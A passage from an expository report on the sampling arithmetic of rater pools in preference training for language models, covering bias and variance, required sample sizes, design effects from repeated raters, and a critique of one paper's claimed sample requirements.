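# Sampling arithmetic for rater pools in preference training

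## What a preference dataset samples and what it is meant to estimate

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model using people's choices between candidate answers. Developers start with a model that predicts text and usually fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. This teaches the model to follow instructions, but many qualities developers want, such as tact or the right amount of detail, are hard to capture in a single correct answer. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So developers show people a prompt (the text a user sends to the model) with two answers, ask them to choose, and train the model on the choices. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

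Only a few people make these choices, and they see a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will later send. A preference dataset is therefore a sample, and as with an opinion poll, one can ask whose views it estimates and how large the error is.

In this report, a *pair* is one prompt and two candidate answers to it. A *judgment* is one rater's choice on one pair; many papers call it a comparison or an annotation. The *rater pool* is the people whose judgments enter the dataset, and the *target population* is the people whose preferences the developer wants to estimate. The *preference share* of a pair is the fraction of the target population that would choose its first answer.

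### From judgments to a trained model

In the standard pipeline, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, the judgments first train a *reward model*. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, a score r for a given answer to a given prompt. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

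P(rater chooses the first answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, the first has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose ten raters judge a pair of answers and seven prefer the first. If the reward model could score this pair independently of all others, the best fit would put the first answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, the lead at which the formula returns 70%. This lead is the pool's own split expressed in different units, and the formula has no term for anyone outside the pool. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the formula's output, so judgments determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

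The developer then tunes the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training can otherwise favor answers that score well only through the reward model's mistakes. Other methods skip the reward model. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), the starting point for *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026). DPO defines an answer's score as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen reference copy. The difference between two such scores, times a constant, goes into the same S-shaped formula. Both approaches use the same judgments, so any problem with the sample also affects DPO.

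In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described an early version of this work. When they trained their reward model on helpfulness data alone, its probabilities closely matched raters' actual choices. They inferred that people who talk to the finished model would prefer it at a predictable rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution", and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

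### Three draws

Each judgment in a preference dataset involves sampling a rater, a prompt and two answers, though developers rarely pick any of these at random.

People differ, so a fresh pool of the same size would produce somewhat different shares. This sampling error shrinks as the pool grows, provided the developer recruits at random from the target population. Pool bias arises because the people who can enter the pool differ from the target population, and it does not shrink as the pool grows. Anthropic's raters were United States workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers from Upwork. At an early stage, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data.

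The prompts are also a skewed sample. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of the prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model built from GPT-3, from customers who tried early versions on a test page. They capped each customer at 200 prompts. The customers had mostly come off a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. At Anthropic, the raters wrote the prompts themselves, so each rater judged responses to their own prompts. When two raters' judgments differ, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the raters or their prompts.

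Of the things a preference dataset samples, the answers are the easiest to forget. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had curated to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had language models answer the same prompts, sampling four answers from each model in the usual way. On average, only 15% of these sets contained at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that stressed economic and physical security. Explicitly asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

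If someone in mourning would like a religious condolence but both candidates are secular, the rater's choice records something else, perhaps a preference for shorter sentences. Hiring a thousand more raters for that pair would not help. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary and diversified answer sets. Models trained on the ordinary sets beat the originals at expressing a chosen value only about as often as chance, while those trained on the diversified sets did so roughly 70 to 90% of the time. A language model made the choices in that experiment, so it isolates the effect of the answers from human disagreement.

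Even after the three draws, a developer can alter the sample by discarding judgments. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred an answer and kept only the judgments above the weakest level. Suppose that of 100 people, 30 slightly prefer the first answer, 25 clearly prefer it and 45 clearly prefer the second. The first answer's preference share is 55%, but discarding the slight preferences reduces it to 25 out of 70, or 36%, so the majority now favors the second answer. These numbers were chosen to show a large effect, but the filter does change what the data estimate, from preferences among all people to preferences among those with a clear preference.

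### Bias, variance and total error

Statisticians describe the quality of an estimate by imagining that someone repeats the whole sampling procedure many times. *Bias* is the gap between the average of the estimates and the true value. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root is the *standard error*. Total error, the *root mean squared error*, is the square root of the average squared distance from the truth. An identity connects them:

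mean squared error = bias² + variance

In the following illustration, the true preference share is 60%. One developer polls a small random sample of the target population, and another polls a large crowd from a single website. The illustration uses four repetitions to represent many.

| | Small random sample | Large website crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Four estimates (%) | 52, 68, 57, 63 | 64, 68, 66, 70 |
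| Average (%) | 60 | 67 |
| Bias (points) | 0 | 7 |
| Variance (points²) | 36.5 | 5 |
| Standard error (points) | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Root mean squared error (points) | 6.0 | 7.3 |

For the website crowd, the squared errors are 16, 64, 36 and 100, with an average of 54, which is 7² + 5. The crowd's estimates are much closer to one another than the random sample's, but less accurate. If both developers hired enough additional people to eliminate the scatter, the random sample's error would fall to zero and the crowd's to 7 points.

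A developer can estimate the variance from how much the judgments in the dataset differ, but can't detect the bias from the dataset alone. A developer who polls only the website sees 64, 68, 66 and 70, which are close enough together to make a biased estimate look reliable.

### Three quantities one might want

"What people prefer" can mean at least three numbers. The first is the preference share on a single pair. The second is the average share over a distribution of prompts, weighted by how often users send similar prompts. The third is the share within a group, such as one country or religion, either on a single pair or as an average.

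The average share of raters who prefer the first answer is meaningful only if the answers are ordered by a rule. If the order is arbitrary, the average stays near 50%. Usually the new model's answer comes first and the old model's second, which makes the average a win rate. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, on prompts from customers they had excluded from the training data.

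Here is an illustrative population in which group A makes up 70% and group B 30%. The first answer is always the shorter one.

| Prompt | Share of traffic | Group A | Group B | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a grieving friend | 20% | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| Recipe | 50% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Job application | 30% | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| Average over traffic | | 56% | 58% | 56.6% |

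The groups' averages are close, at 56% and 58%, but they differ by 50 points on the grieving friend pair. A developer who wants to set one general style can use the average in the bottom row, and one judgment on each of many pairs may be enough to estimate it. To find out how to answer the grieving friend, the developer needs judgments from many people on that one pair, including enough people from group B if group B matters separately.

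Averages can hide a poor fit to small groups in real data too. Imai and colleagues trained a small model with DPO on two public datasets and measured how well it fitted the choices of raters with different levels of education. The fit tended to be worse for the less common levels, but this barely affected the average over all judgments because those raters had contributed few of them. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that the average is always the right aim. They suggest that when a text mostly affects a minority, the judgments of raters from that minority might deserve more weight.

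### The target population comes first

Suppose the developer of the illustrative product expands into another country, and group B now makes up 60% of users. The share who prefer the short reply to the grieving friend rises from 45% to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%, so the short reply becomes the preferred answer even though nobody has changed their mind.

The question "how many raters are enough?" can't be answered without specifying the population whose preferences are being estimated. Error is the distance between an estimate and the true value, and the true value depends on who counts. If the aim is to know what 40 particular contractors prefer, those 40 are a complete census, and no error from the draw of raters remains. The same 40 are a modest sample of an agency's workforce, or a very odd sample of humanity. Bias is also undefined until someone picks the population.

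Ouyang and colleagues name several groups whose preferences a dataset could be meant to estimate: the organization that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products and the wider public whom the model may affect. A product's users, a country's adults and humanity are all defensible choices, but each requires a different list to recruit from. "Users" is also ambiguous, because counting each user once gives a person who writes twice a year the same weight as one who writes all day, while counting each message once lets heavy users dominate.

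### When representing a population is the aim

Some developers never intended their data to estimate what a population prefers, so it would be unfair to fault the data for failing to do so. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's own standard to cases the developer has no time to judge. The true value is the verdict the developer would have given. A rater who departs from it has made a mistake, and the developer may overrule or dismiss them. Calls for a representative pool are, in Coyne's word, "misplaced" here.

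Under *evidence*, raters tell the developer something the developer does not know. If this is a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, expertise matters more than proportions. For harms that outsiders fail to anticipate, Coyne wants a wide range of raters, though still not a proportional one. If the developer wants to learn what a community believes or prefers, such as whether its members find a word offensive, the usual method is to sample the community in proportion.

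Under *authority*, the raters' choice binds the developer because of who the raters are, somewhat as a jury's verdict does. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a politically controversial question or decline. The raters' only claim to this authority is that they are a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer must also have agreed to be bound by their choice.

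Sampling arithmetic for populations applies to evidence about preferences and to authority. It has little to do with extension, where the useful number is how often raters match the developer. How to interpret an agreement rate can also depend on the raters' role. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's raters agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time. Under extension, the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers is error. If the raters stand for a population, disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure, and removing dissenters to raise the agreement rate damages the estimate.

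Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI screened rater applicants for agreement with its researchers. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 work as evidence because the company let raters use their own sense of "helpful" and did not filter them by agreement. The InstructGPT label is probably too simple, since Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the raters' preferences and, through the prompts, the customers' preferences, as well as their own.

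InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne notes that such an instruction does not specify whose standard applies. Some raters will guess at company policy, while others will report their own view or what they think most people would say. Their judgments are then recorded in the same column even though they measure different things, and adding more raters does not separate them.

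### Published pool sizes

Few developers have published the size of a rater pool. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Imai and colleagues interpret the original paper on Anthropic's 2022 dataset as reporting about 115 raters, and Zhang and colleagues use the same figure in a comparison of public datasets. That comparison also includes PRISM, which academic researchers released in 2024, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built at Meta in 2025. Community Alignment uses deliberately varied answers and raters from five countries.

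| Dataset | Year | Raters | Judgments | Judgments per rater (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | about 40 | not given; 33,000 prompts | – |
| Anthropic | 2022 | about 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 |
| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 | about 18 |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 3,603 | 233,319 | about 65 |

The last column is a simple average, so it doesn't show how heavily Anthropic's data relied on a few workers. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. If raters ranked each prompt once, the 33,000 prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million judgments from about 40 people. Imai and colleagues report 3,196 raters for Community Alignment, but the table uses the figure from the dataset's own paper.

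Only part of a rater pool may be selected to represent a population. Just 473 of PRISM's raters and 2,215 of Community Alignment's belong to subsets that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A large pool also doesn't guarantee that several people rate the same prompt. Anthropic's data and PRISM have one rater per prompt, while Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. When estimating the share of people who prefer one response in a single pair, the sample is those ten or so raters, not the whole pool.

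Much less is public about the commercial models of 2025 and 2026. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest ones is unknown. When an AI system supplies the judgment, no people are sampled. Lambert writes as a practitioner and does not systematically count model reports. Coyne, in a survey of the literature, finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers chose and instructed their raters. An outsider cannot compute a standard error for a commercial model's preference data, let alone a bias, without knowing how many raters there were, how they entered the pool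 and how many judgments each made.

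## How many randomly drawn people one pair needs

In the simplest case, the developer has a single fixed pair and a complete list of the target population. The developer draws n people from the list at random, and each of them judges the pair once. Everyone on the list is equally likely to be drawn, so there is no pool bias, and all of the error comes from random sampling.

### The variance of an estimated share

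Record a judgment as 1 if the rater chooses the first answer and as 0 otherwise. If the preference share is p, a random person's record is 1 with probability p, so the records average p over many draws. A record of 1 misses that average by 1 − p, and a record of 0 misses it by p. The variance of one record is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n records has variance np(1 − p). The estimated share is this sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

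variance of the estimated share = p(1 − p) / n

With a true share of 60% and 100 raters, the variance is 0.24/100 and the standard error is 4.9 points. The small random sample in the earlier illustration had a standard error of 6 points, which corresponds to about 67 people. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

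The product p(1 − p) is largest for an even split, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when 90% of people agree, so pairs that divide the population need the most raters. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) similarly advise people who run labeling tasks, as a rule of thumb, to use more raters when they expect more disagreement.

Unless n is very small or the split very lopsided, the estimates follow a bell curve around the true share, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. That distance is the margin of error, e. Solving for n gives

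n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For an even split and a margin of 5 points, the required sample size is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16, which rounds up to 385 people.

| Margin of error (95% confidence) | True share 50% | True share 70% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 81 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 323 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 897 | 385 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 8,068 | 3,458 |

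A developer who doesn't yet know the share should use the sample sizes in the 50% column, which are large enough for any split. The confidence level applies to one pair at a time. If a developer polls 385 people on each of 1,000 evenly split pairs, about 50 of the estimates will be off by more than 5 points.

Preference datasets fall far short of these numbers on individual pairs. Even Community Alignment's most heavily rated prompts have only about ten raters each, and ten randomly drawn people give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points on an evenly split pair. Ten raters are usually enough to distinguish a 90–10 split from an even one, but not a 60–40 split from a 40–60 one.

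### What small panels get wrong

Sometimes a developer only wants to know which answer most people prefer. This is easier than estimating the exact share, but small panels still often get it wrong when opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of the population prefers the first answer. A single random rater picks the second answer 40% of the time. A panel of three has the wrong majority if two or three of its members prefer the second answer, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%.

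| Raters on the panel | Wrong majority, 55–45 split | Wrong majority, 60–40 split | Wrong majority, 70–30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 32% | 16% |
| 25 | 31% | 15% | 2% |
| 101 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |

When people split 60–40 on a pair, increasing the panel from one rater to three raises the chance that its verdict matches the majority view by only about 5 percentage points. The two extra raters change the verdict only if both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4% and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%, so new errors offset most of the corrections.

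A panel is "wrong" when its majority prefers a different answer from the population's majority. Individual raters who prefer the less popular answer are not mistaken. In datasets with one rater per prompt, such as Anthropic's and PRISM, about four in ten judgments on 60–40 pairs will favor the minority's answer, which correctly reflects the population's split. A reward model can also combine evidence from many pairs, so a single judgment per pair is more useful than the table suggests.

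Recording only the majority's choice does more harm. Kraus and Kroll describe this as a common way to settle disagreement, treating the most frequent label as the truth and discarding the rest. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter answer on each of many pairs, and the developer keeps only the majority label from a panel of five. The shorter answer then wins 68.3% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matched those labels would put the shorter answer ahead by ln(0.683/0.317), or about 0.77, while the population's actual split corresponds to a lead of 0.41. Larger panels exaggerate the lead further. With panels of 101, the shorter answer would win 98% of the labels. Keeping all five judgments avoids the problem at no extra cost.

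### Why the size of the population drops out

None of these sample sizes depends on the size of the population, though many people find this hard to believe. *Can you really gauge the sentiments of the total U.S. population* (Keeter, 2010) responds to a reader who asked the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, how 1,146 respondents could represent nearly 300 million people. It repeats the pollsters' stock reply that anyone who doubts random sampling should ask the doctor to take all of their blood at the next blood test.

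The formula p(1 − p)/n is exact if the developer can draw the same person twice. Real surveys don't do this, and the variance is then slightly smaller. Vrbik (2024), in *Lecture*, a set of university notes on finite populations, derives the adjustment for a population of N people:

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The last fraction is the finite-population correction. It arises because each draw changes who is left. After someone who prefers the first answer leaves the list, the remaining people are a little less likely to prefer it, so later draws tend to offset earlier ones. This matters in a town of 100, but in a country of 300 million, removing one person changes almost nothing, and the fraction stays very close to 1. If the developer polls everybody, n equals N and the variance is zero.

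Solving the corrected formula for n, again with an even split, gives the number of people needed from populations of different sizes.

| Population | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 92 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 278 | 517 | 906 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 965 | 4,900 |
| 1 million | 385 | 1,066 | 9,513 |
| 8 billion | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |

At a margin of 3 points, a sample drawn from everyone on Earth needs only two more raters than one drawn from a million people. The finite population correction can only lower the number of raters needed, and it matters only when the sample is a sizable part of the population. According to PEAS's *Finite Populations Corrections*, a teaching resource for survey analysts, sampling one person in ten reduces the standard error by 5%, and sampling half the population reduces it by about 30%. It advises ignoring the correction when the sample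 is less than 5% of the population.

PEAS also restricts the correction to conclusions about the population at the time of the survey. A developer who polls all 500 current users of a product knows exactly what those 500 prefer. But they are at best a sample from a larger group if the developer wants to know what next year's users will prefer, so the ordinary formula applies.

Keeter says the blood test comparison holds only if everyone in the population has some chance of entering the sample and the pollster can calculate that chance. A drop of blood represents the rest because circulation mixes the blood, but a country's population isn't mixed, so pollsters have to draw people at random. Pollsters can also check their estimates against election results. Keeter reports that Pew's final estimate in 2004 was 51% to 48%, which matched the actual margin exactly. A developer estimating a preference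 share has no election result to check it against and rarely learns what the whole population would have chosen.

### A study with 80 raters and 50 questions

Kraus and Kroll, of Cisco, published one of the few illustrations of how human judgments on AI-related material stabilize as the sample grows. They had to choose between two filters meant to stop controversial questions to a workplace chatbot. They took 50 questions that one filter flagged and the other let through, and asked people recruited on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response. Participants could say yes, maybe or no. They were rating single items rather than choosing between two answers, but the same sampling logic applies.

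The 80 people who passed the attention check each judged ten questions, which produced 800 judgments, or about 16 for each of the 50 questions. Kraus and Kroll scored the options 1, 2 and 3, averaged the scores for each question, and plotted the distribution of the averages. They then repeated the plot with subsets of 100, 300 and 600 judgments. The larger the subset, the closer its curve came to the curve for all 800.

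The variance formula predicts this. On a scale from 1 to 3, the standard deviation of individual answers can't exceed 1, so the standard error of a question's average is at most 1/√n. A subset of 100 judgments has about two per question, which gives a standard error of up to 0.71. With 600 judgments, or about 12 per question, the standard error is at most 0.29. Small subsets also make the questions look more different than they are, because random scatter adds to the real differences between their averages.

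Kraus and Kroll go further and conclude that the full sample shows what they would find if they surveyed all their users. The plot can't support that conclusion, because subsets of any dataset converge on that dataset, whether or not it resembles anybody else. For 600 judgments out of 800, the square root of the finite-population correction is √(200/799), or about 0.5. The subset's average therefore typically lies about half as far from the full sample's average as it would from the average of a large population. At 800, the distance is zero because the subset is the full sample. A fairer test would compare the results with a second, independently recruited sample.

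Sixteen judgments give only a rough estimate for an individual question, with a margin of error of about 25 points if people are evenly divided between yes and no. Agreement between the raters was also low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraus and Kroll needed less precision for their practical conclusion because they wanted to know whether people generally considered the flagged questions subjective. Most people did, and the researchers chose the stricter filter. But even for that overall average, 80 people who judge ten questions each provide less information than 800 people who judge one each.

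### Does global representation take ten million samples?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, arrive at far larger numbers. They argue that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values, resist disturbances and remain feasible to compute. They write in the abstract that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while true global representation requires 10 million to 100 million. The body of the paper doesn't derive the larger figure. The smaller one is also doubtful if "samples" means judgments, because Anthropic's 2022 dataset alone has 169,352 judgments.

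We can check the claim using the paper's definition of representativeness. Let π be a policy, which is a trained model treated as a rule for answering prompts, and let V_h(π) be the value that person h assigns to it. The policy is ε-representative if the estimate of its value lies within ε of the average of V_h(π) over the population. The abstract sets ε below 0.01. How small that is depends on the scale of the values, so let them run from 0 to 1. For example, V_h(π) could be the fraction of prompts on which person h would prefer this model's answer to another model's.

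This is a population average, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far a random sample's average can stray from it. For n independent draws with values between 0 and 1:

P(sample average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for n gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.01, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 people. This is about twice the 9,604 in the earlier table because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of values within the range, not just the bell curve. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population. The inequality also holds when nobody enters the sample twice, and *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) proves sharper versions for finite populations, so the figure doesn't need to be raised when the population is finite.

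Each of the 18,445 people needs to make only one judgment, because a random person's judgment of a random prompt from the model's traffic is a 0 or a 1 whose expected value is the average in the definition. So for one fixed policy, the claim of 10 million to 100 million is roughly 500 to 5,000 times too high.

One reason to want more people is that the policy may not have been fixed before the ratings were collected. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, compares testing a prediction rule to flipping a biased coin to learn its bias, but the comparison fails if someone used the same data to select the rule. The winner among many candidates probably owes part of its score to luck. A developer who compares 1,000 policies can guard against this by requiring all 1,000 estimates to be within 0.01 at once. Dividing the 5% risk among them raises the requirement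 to ln(40,000)/0.0002, or 52,984 people, if everyone rates every policy. For a million policies it is 87,522. The number of people grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, but the number of ratings grows much faster.

Estimating each group separately takes more people, because each group needs its own sample. At 18,445 people per group, 10 million people would cover 542 groups and 100 million would cover 5,421. The claim is therefore about right for someone who wants the average within each of a thousand cultures to the nearest point. That is a reasonable goal, and the paper's opening example of raters in San Francisco and Tokyo suggests its authors share it, but their definition averages over everyone.

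Sahoo and colleagues also require robustness, meaning that under a random disturbance, such as a shift in the prompts or corrupted training data, the population's average value must stay above a minimum with probability at least 1 − δ. In the abstract, they set δ below 0.001. If a developer could draw disturbances at random and test the policy under each, it would take 2,995 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001. If every test used 18,445 fresh judgments, the total would be about 55 million, which is within the claimed range. Sahoo and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it probably overstates the total, since a test that only has to show that a policy clears a minimum can often use far fewer judgments.

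The paper does state two lower bounds. The first is that the worst-case version of the problem needs at least on the order of |A| × |H| / ε² samples, where |A| is the number of disturbances and |H| is the number of people. With a single disturbance, 8 billion people and ε = 0.01, this comes to 80 trillion, up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't produce the abstract's figure either. It also grows in proportion to the population, although estimating an average from randomly drawn people doesn't require a sample that grows this way. The second bound, κ × 2^d / (ε²nδ), where d is the number of dimensions of context, counts computing operations rather than people. The paper contains no proof of either bound, although the abstract refers to proving the result. Its limitations section describes the arguments as "complexity sketches" and says that their worst-case reasoning "may overstate the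 costs".

Sahoo and colleagues estimate that current systems use about 1,000 samples and have an error of about 0.3, but they give no data to support this. For 1,000 randomly drawn people, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most 0.043 at 95% confidence. If the true error is 0.3, a shortage of samples can explain only a small part of it. A better explanation is that raters come from similar backgrounds, which Sahoo and colleagues also criticize. Ten million more judgments from the same kind of people would not reduce the error this causes.

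## Repeated judgments from the same raters

The sample sizes for a single pair assumed that each judgment came from a different person, which is rarely true of preference datasets. The average rater in Anthropic's 2022 dataset made about 1,470 judgments, and InstructGPT's 40 contractors may have made 5,000 to 30,000 each. Someone who likes short answers today will probably like them tomorrow, so after a few hundred of that person's judgments, the developer learns little from the next one about that person and nothing about anyone else.

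### The design effect

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people choose the shorter of two answers, averaged over prompts. The developer records each judgment as 1 if the rater chooses the shorter answer and 0 otherwise. Each judgment uses a different, randomly drawn prompt, because using the same prompt for several judgments would add a separate source of error.

Each rater has a personal rate, the fraction of all prompts on which they would choose the shorter answer. These rates average p over the population. The variance of one record is p(1 − p), as before, and it has two parts: the variance of the personal rates, and the scatter of each rater's choices around their own rate. The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share that comes from the personal rates (it has nothing to do with a reward model's scores):

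r = variance of personal rates / p(1 − p)

If everyone had the same rate, r would be 0. If half the population always chose the shorter answer and the other half never did, r would be 1, and one judgment from a rater would be enough to predict all their others. An r of 0.05 means that raters differ fairly mildly. When p is 50%, personal rates then have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so about two thirds of raters choose the shorter answer between 39% and 61% of the time.

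The same r is the correlation between two judgments by one rater. If a rater makes m judgments, the variance of their sum contains m variances of p(1 − p), plus a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of judgments. Adding these up over n raters and dividing by the squared number of judgments gives

variance of the average = p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first factor is the variance if each of the nm judgments came from a different person. The term in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which reusing the same raters multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

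If 40 raters make 1,000 judgments each and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. The 40,000 judgments then give the same precision as 40,000/50.95, or about 785, people making one judgment each. If opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error is 3.5 points, but a developer who treated the judgments as independent would report 0.5 points.

Writing the variance another way shows why more work doesn't help much:

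variance of the average = p(1 − p) × [r/n + (1 − r)/(nm)]

More judgments from the same raters shrink only the second term, so reducing the first requires more raters. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds n/r, which is 40/0.05 = 800.

| Raters | Judgments each | Total judgments | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 276 | 3.0 |
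| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 672 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 785 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 798 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 6,723 | 0.6 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 27,586 | 0.3 |

The claim that more annotations reduce variance is therefore fully true only when the annotations come from new raters. Another 360,000 judgments from the same 40 people would add 13 to the effective sample size, while spreading the original 40,000 judgments over 400 people would add almost 6,000.

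Ignoring the design effect also creates false findings. Suppose the population is evenly split between the outputs of two models, and a developer tests for a winner at the usual 5% level. With 40 raters and 1,000 judgments each, a developer who assumes independence would find a winner about 78% of the time, because the standard error would be about a seventh of what it should be. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) documents the same problem in studies of automatic summaries. Only 26 of the 95 studies it surveyed described their design in full, so most can't be checked. A study with 100 summaries and three judgments of each, for example, might have used three people or 300. If r is 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 50 in the first case and 300 in the second.

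The usual reward model also has no term for who made a judgment because, as Liu and colleagues note, the standard preference model assumes that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism. They point to paired-comparison models with random effects, which give each rater an adjustment. Such a model can give more accurate uncertainty estimates, but it can't add judgments from people who weren't sampled.

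### Unlucky pools

A random pool of 40 people from the earlier illustrative population contains 12 members of group B on average, but about one pool in nine contains eight or fewer. Most of group B prefers the short reply to the grieving friend, so in a pool with eight group B members, expected support for that reply is 40%, compared with 45% in the population. Collecting more judgments from the same 40 people doesn't change the proportion of group B in the pool.

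This error is variance rather than bias, even though the pool is unrepresentative. Pools with 16 or more members of group B are about as common and err in the other direction, so the average over repeated draws is right. A larger random draw would fix the problem.

### Unequal workloads

So far every rater has done the same amount of work. When workloads differ, the busiest raters' tastes dominate the average, and the number of raters n in the formula gives way to a smaller one:

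effective number of raters = (total judgments)² / (sum of squared workloads)

Suppose eight of the 40 raters make 4,000 judgments each and the other 32 make 250 each, so the total is still 40,000. The squared workloads add up to 8 × 4,000² + 32 × 250², or 130 million. The effective number of raters is the square of the total, 1.6 billion, divided by 130 million, or 12.3. The ceiling falls from 800 to 246, and the effective sample size falls from 785 to 245.

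Real crowds can be more lopsided than this. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed workers on three large image-annotation datasets, and in each the busiest fifth did roughly 90% of the work. Even if those workers split their 90% equally, the effective number of raters would be a quarter of the headcount. Bai and colleagues reported that early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. If that concentration held for Anthropic's whole dataset, which had about 115 raters, the effective number would be at most 31. With r at 0.05, the ceiling for 169,352 judgments would then be about 620.

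Capping each rater's workload avoids the loss. Giving less weight to judgments from raters who contribute many also avoids it, though weighting itself reduces precision.

### Rankings

When one rater ranks nine answers to one prompt, the ranking produces 36 pairwise comparisons without increasing the number of raters.

The pairs also depend on one another for a reason unrelated to lasting taste. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, then A is above C without any further choice. Similarly, if the shortest of nine answers happens to be the best, it wins eight pairs at once. For a rater who doesn't care about length, so that every order of the K answers is equally likely, the number of pairs that the shorter answer wins has variance K(K − 1)(2K + 5)/72, a standard result for rank correlations. For nine answers this is 23, compared with 9 for 36 independent coin flips. The design effect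 is 23/9, or about 2.6, so the 36 pairs count as about 14 independent ones. Four ranked answers yield six pairs, which count as about four.

OpenAI had this problem when it trained InstructGPT's reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model overfit in a single pass through the data if they shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt as a unit.

### How large is the correlation?

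The value of 0.05 is illustrative. Measurements for choices between two answers are hard to find, and the closest ones are for ratings of single items.

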